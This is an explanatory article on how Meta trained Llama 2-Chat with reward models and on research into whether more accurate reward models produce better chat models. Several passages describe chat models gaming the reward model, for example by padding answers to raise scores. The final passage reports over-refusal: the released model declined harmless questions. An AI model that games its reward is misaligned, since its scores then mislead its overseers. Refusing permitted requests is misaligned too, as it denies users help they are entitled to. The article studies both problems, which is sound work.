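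Llama 2's reward models could only output a score, and had to infer the reasons for annotators' choices from the choices themselves. The judge kept its ability to read and write, and could already compare responses before this training. Without rubrics, the same 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.4%. The judge's training examples also included the reasons, in rubrics and explanations from a 235-billion-parameter language model.

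A few thousand examples may be enough to teach a capable model to follow a procedure like this. But learning a specific group's preferences from their choices alone is a different task, so we can't infer from the judge's early plateau how many comparisons it takes.

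## Whether more accurate reward models made better chat models

Touvron and colleagues argued that, everything else being equal, an improvement in the reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat". Llama 2-Chat did improve over five rounds of RLHF (V1 to V5), but so much else changed between rounds that we can't tell how much of the improvement came from more accurate reward models. Later experiments with tighter controls found that a better reward model often helps, though by less than you would expect from its test scores.

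### One round of training

In each round, annotators compared responses from the newest chat models, and Meta retrained the reward models with those comparisons added. It then used the best reward model available to train the next chat model, whose responses annotators compared in the following round. The previous chat model also answered prompts in that round, so Meta could tell from the annotators' choices whether the new one was worse.

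Touvron and colleagues give two reasons for collecting preference data in rounds. New batches brought more prompts and allowed Meta to train better reward models. The reward models also needed comparisons of the latest chat model's responses, because distribution shift would otherwise have reduced their accuracy. Accuracy had not levelled off as data was added, which was a reason to expect gains from further annotation, but the paper does not present this as the reason for the rounds. Even if accuracy had levelled off, Meta would still have needed new comparisons as its chat model changed.

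### Rejection sampling up to V4

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling fine-tuning. The latest chat model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the next version on the highest-scoring response, much as it had earlier trained on answers written by people.

Rejection sampling trains the chat model on the responses that the reward model scores highest, so its potential gain is limited by how much better the best response is than a typical one. In tests with up to 100 responses per prompt, the highest score kept rising with more responses, while the median stayed flat. Meta also had to readjust the sampling temperature as the chat model changed. It generated responses only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller chat models on the selected ones, so the smaller models' quality depended on the large model's responses as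 well as on the reward model.

Meta trained V3 only on responses from V2, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, Meta added the best responses from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

The Llama 2 paper compares the model's lost skill at rhyming to forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Interconnects described it as overfitting to the reward model. Meta's remedy fits forgetting better, because Meta brought back old examples and reported no change to the reward model. Both could have played a part, however, since training with a reward model that gives little weight to rhyme won't preserve the skill. Meta found the problem by reading the model's output, and a rising average reward could easily have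 hidden it.

### PPO and the combined reward

After V4, Meta ran PPO on the model already fine-tuned with rejection sampling. PPO samples new responses from the chat model after each update, whereas rejection sampling collects them all before fine-tuning begins. Meta ran 200 to 400 PPO iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. At about 330 seconds per iteration, PPO on the largest model took 18 to 37 hours.

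PPO's reward for each response was either its safety score or its helpfulness score, depending on Meta's risk tags and the 0.15 safety threshold. On the safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold caught were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, so the tags were needed for the rest. The explanation of a Ponzi scheme that scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety would have passed the threshold, and without a tag on the prompt, its reward would have been 0.98.

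Meta then converted the chosen score s to ln(s / (1 − s)), which undoes the sigmoid. On this scale, 0.98 becomes 3.9 and 0.21 becomes −1.3. It also whitened the results, which normally means rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Finally, it subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

final reward = whitened score − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares how likely the new model's responses are under the new model and under the original model it was trained from. It is zero if the models behave identically and grows as they diverge. Meta set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. With β at 0.01, a divergence of 20 lowers the reward by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation. The penalty makes training more stable and discourages the chat model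 from drifting towards unusual text that scores well but people dislike.

### Progress from V1 to V5

Meta tracked Llama 2-Chat's progress by comparing each version's responses with ChatGPT's. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both helpfulness and safety after V3. This method may have favoured Llama 2-Chat, since Meta had trained it to score well with those reward models. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

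Human evaluators found a smaller gap than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Excluding ties, it won 52.6%. These prompts differed from those in the GPT-4 test, so the change of judge may not explain the whole difference. They also included no coding or reasoning tasks. The result places the finished model roughly level with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT but doesn't measure its improvement since V1.

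Comparing the rounds also can't isolate the effect of reward-model accuracy, because the comparisons, prompts and reward models all changed between rounds. After V3, Meta widened the pool of responses for rejection sampling and added Ghost Attention, a technique that helps the model follow an instruction throughout a conversation. After V4, it added PPO. Each version also learned from responses written by a stronger predecessor, which could have helped even if the reward model had stayed the same.

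Testing whether more accurate reward models made better chat models would require several copies of one chat model, trained with the same prompts and algorithm but with reward models trained on different numbers of human comparisons. People would then judge the resulting chat models. Meta doesn't report an experiment like this.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

A chat model trained for a high reward can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They treated its score, the "gold" reward, as true quality. They used most of the 100,000 comparisons it labelled to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against these with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which picks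 the highest-scoring of n responses and leaves the chat model unchanged.

The gold reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

PPO: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a reflects the early gain and b how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, reward peaks at d = a / 2b, where R = a² / 4b. Halving b would double both the peak reward and its distance from the starting model. A better reward model can therefore raise quality and allow more optimization before quality falls.

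With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no gain, but training once on four times as many did, so in this setup, at least, the benefit came from new comparisons and not just from more training steps.

At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds for Llama 2, Meta's penalty could limit the damage from a flawed reward model but could not substitute for a more accurate one.

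Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one. The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 AI-labelled comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The highest gold reward each model could achieve grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model, although a plain logarithm did almost as well.

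This kind of growth is slow but doesn't plateau. If it continued beyond 300,000 comparisons, the last doubling of Llama 2's data would have added about 70% as much as a doubling from 600 to 1,200. The theory also suggests that the best KL divergence at which to stop optimizing grows with ln M, so each doubling of the data raises it by only about 0.7.

These results support Meta's claim, with some reservations. The researchers found each peak by checking the gold reward, which is much harder when the standard is human judgment. They selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a chat model. The pattern held when they simulated disagreement by making about a third of the labels differ from the gold ranking, but they left tests with real human preferences to future work.

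### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* had people compare chat models trained with nine different reward models. Each reward model chose among 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on its choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting chat models.

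Accuracy on human preferences predicted the results better than any other measure in the benchmark. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to the categories where a reward model did worst, perhaps because a chat model can exploit any weak area. But with only nine reward models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.80 runs from about 0.3 to 0.96.

A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better chat model. One with 59.1% accuracy on hard prompts produced a chat model with an Arena score of 1200, while one with 62.4% accuracy produced a score of 1176. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement over the original chat model, which scored 1178. A baseline that judged responses by length alone was 59.8% accurate on the same prompts, higher than three of the nine reward models, but training a chat model with it would mostly make the answers longer.

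The benefit of a more accurate reward model also depends on how developers use it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested how well 113 reward models could pick the best of four responses. The scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The researchers also used each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same chat model with PPO. Low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good chat models if they suited the training setup.

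Malik and colleagues concluded that a reward model needs good accuracy to train a good chat model, but that accuracy alone is not enough. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results when they and the chat model had different origins, or when they had been trained on different kinds of prompts from the chat model. Meta avoided both mismatches by starting its reward models from chat-model checkpoints and training them on comparisons of Llama 2-Chat's responses.

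An experiment with descendants of Llama 2 is a more direct reason for caution. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on either UltraFeedback, which has AI-generated labels, or a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter chat model with PPO, always on UltraFeedback prompts.

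| Reward model | Training data | RewardBench score | Chat model's average score | Chat model's maths score | Chat model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13 billion | Mixture | 79.8 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70 billion | UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70 billion | Mixture | 73.9 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The chat model averaged 56.8 before PPO, so all four reward models helped. But the mixture raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by 18.8 points and lowered the chat model's average by 0.6. The larger UltraFeedback model raised the average slightly, mostly by improving mathematics scores. These results are strong evidence against the idea that benchmark gains carry over directly, but weaker evidence against Meta's plan, because the mixture added other kinds of data, whereas Meta was adding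 comparisons of its own chat model's responses. The averages also cover skills such as factual knowledge and coding, which preference training may barely affect. With the larger reward model, the mixture did improve the chat model's results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge picks the better response.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, also found modest gains. Replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one raised a chat model's average score after PPO from 52.3 to 53.5, compared with 50.7 before RLHF. But on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better chat model. Best-of-n sampling gained much more from the reward models than PPO training did. During PPO, the reward kept rising, but most benchmark results soon levelled off. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in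 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identify exploitation of the reward model and less varied responses as obstacles to getting more from additional prompts.

Larger reward models can be harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a chat model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and the chat model did better on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce chat models with higher ArenaHard scores.

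### Why some errors matter more than others

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some errors can affect training much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case, the strength with which training pushes the model towards a response equals the response's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward. Errors in scoring responses that the chat model almost never writes therefore have little effect.

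Some reward model mistakes help training. Suppose a chat model gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a bad one the rest of the time, with true rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.31. Training pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.114, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69, or 0.007, for the excellent one, so training can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model mistakenly gave the mediocre answer 0, the average would fall to 0.01 and only the excellent answer would become more likely.

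Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy to account for how harmful each error would be. The adjusted measures usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. The researchers concluded that a reward model's usefulness depends on the chat model it trains and the learning algorithm, as well as on how far its scores are from the truth. This conclusion supports Meta's choice to test its reward models on its own chat models' responses, but a given gain in accuracy still doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in chat quality.

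### Meta's checks against overoptimization

Meta knew that its chat model might learn to exploit the reward models, and it protected against this mainly by collecting fresh preference data. Its annotators kept judging new responses, whereas Gao and colleagues optimized against fixed reward models. If V2 had learned to raise its score without improving its answers, annotators could have marked those answers down before Meta trained V3.

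Meta also scored its chat models with a more general reward model trained on open-source comparisons. A rise in Meta's own reward scores alongside a fall in the general model's scores would have been a sign of overoptimization. Touvron and colleagues didn't see this and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. Separately, three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores broadly agreed with their ratings.

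These checks make severe overoptimization less likely, but two reward models can make the same mistakes. Meta had also trained its own on open-source comparisons, so both could have learned the same bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

Average scores can miss problems such as excessive refusals. Interconnects reported that the released model refused harmless questions, such as how to make spicy mayo or kill a computer process, and that its refusal rate reached 27% on Meta's borderline prompts, which look dangerous but aren't. Some users blamed too much RLHF. The training data seems at least partly responsible, since false refusals became more common in Meta's experiment as Meta added safety examples. They remained rare on ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same.
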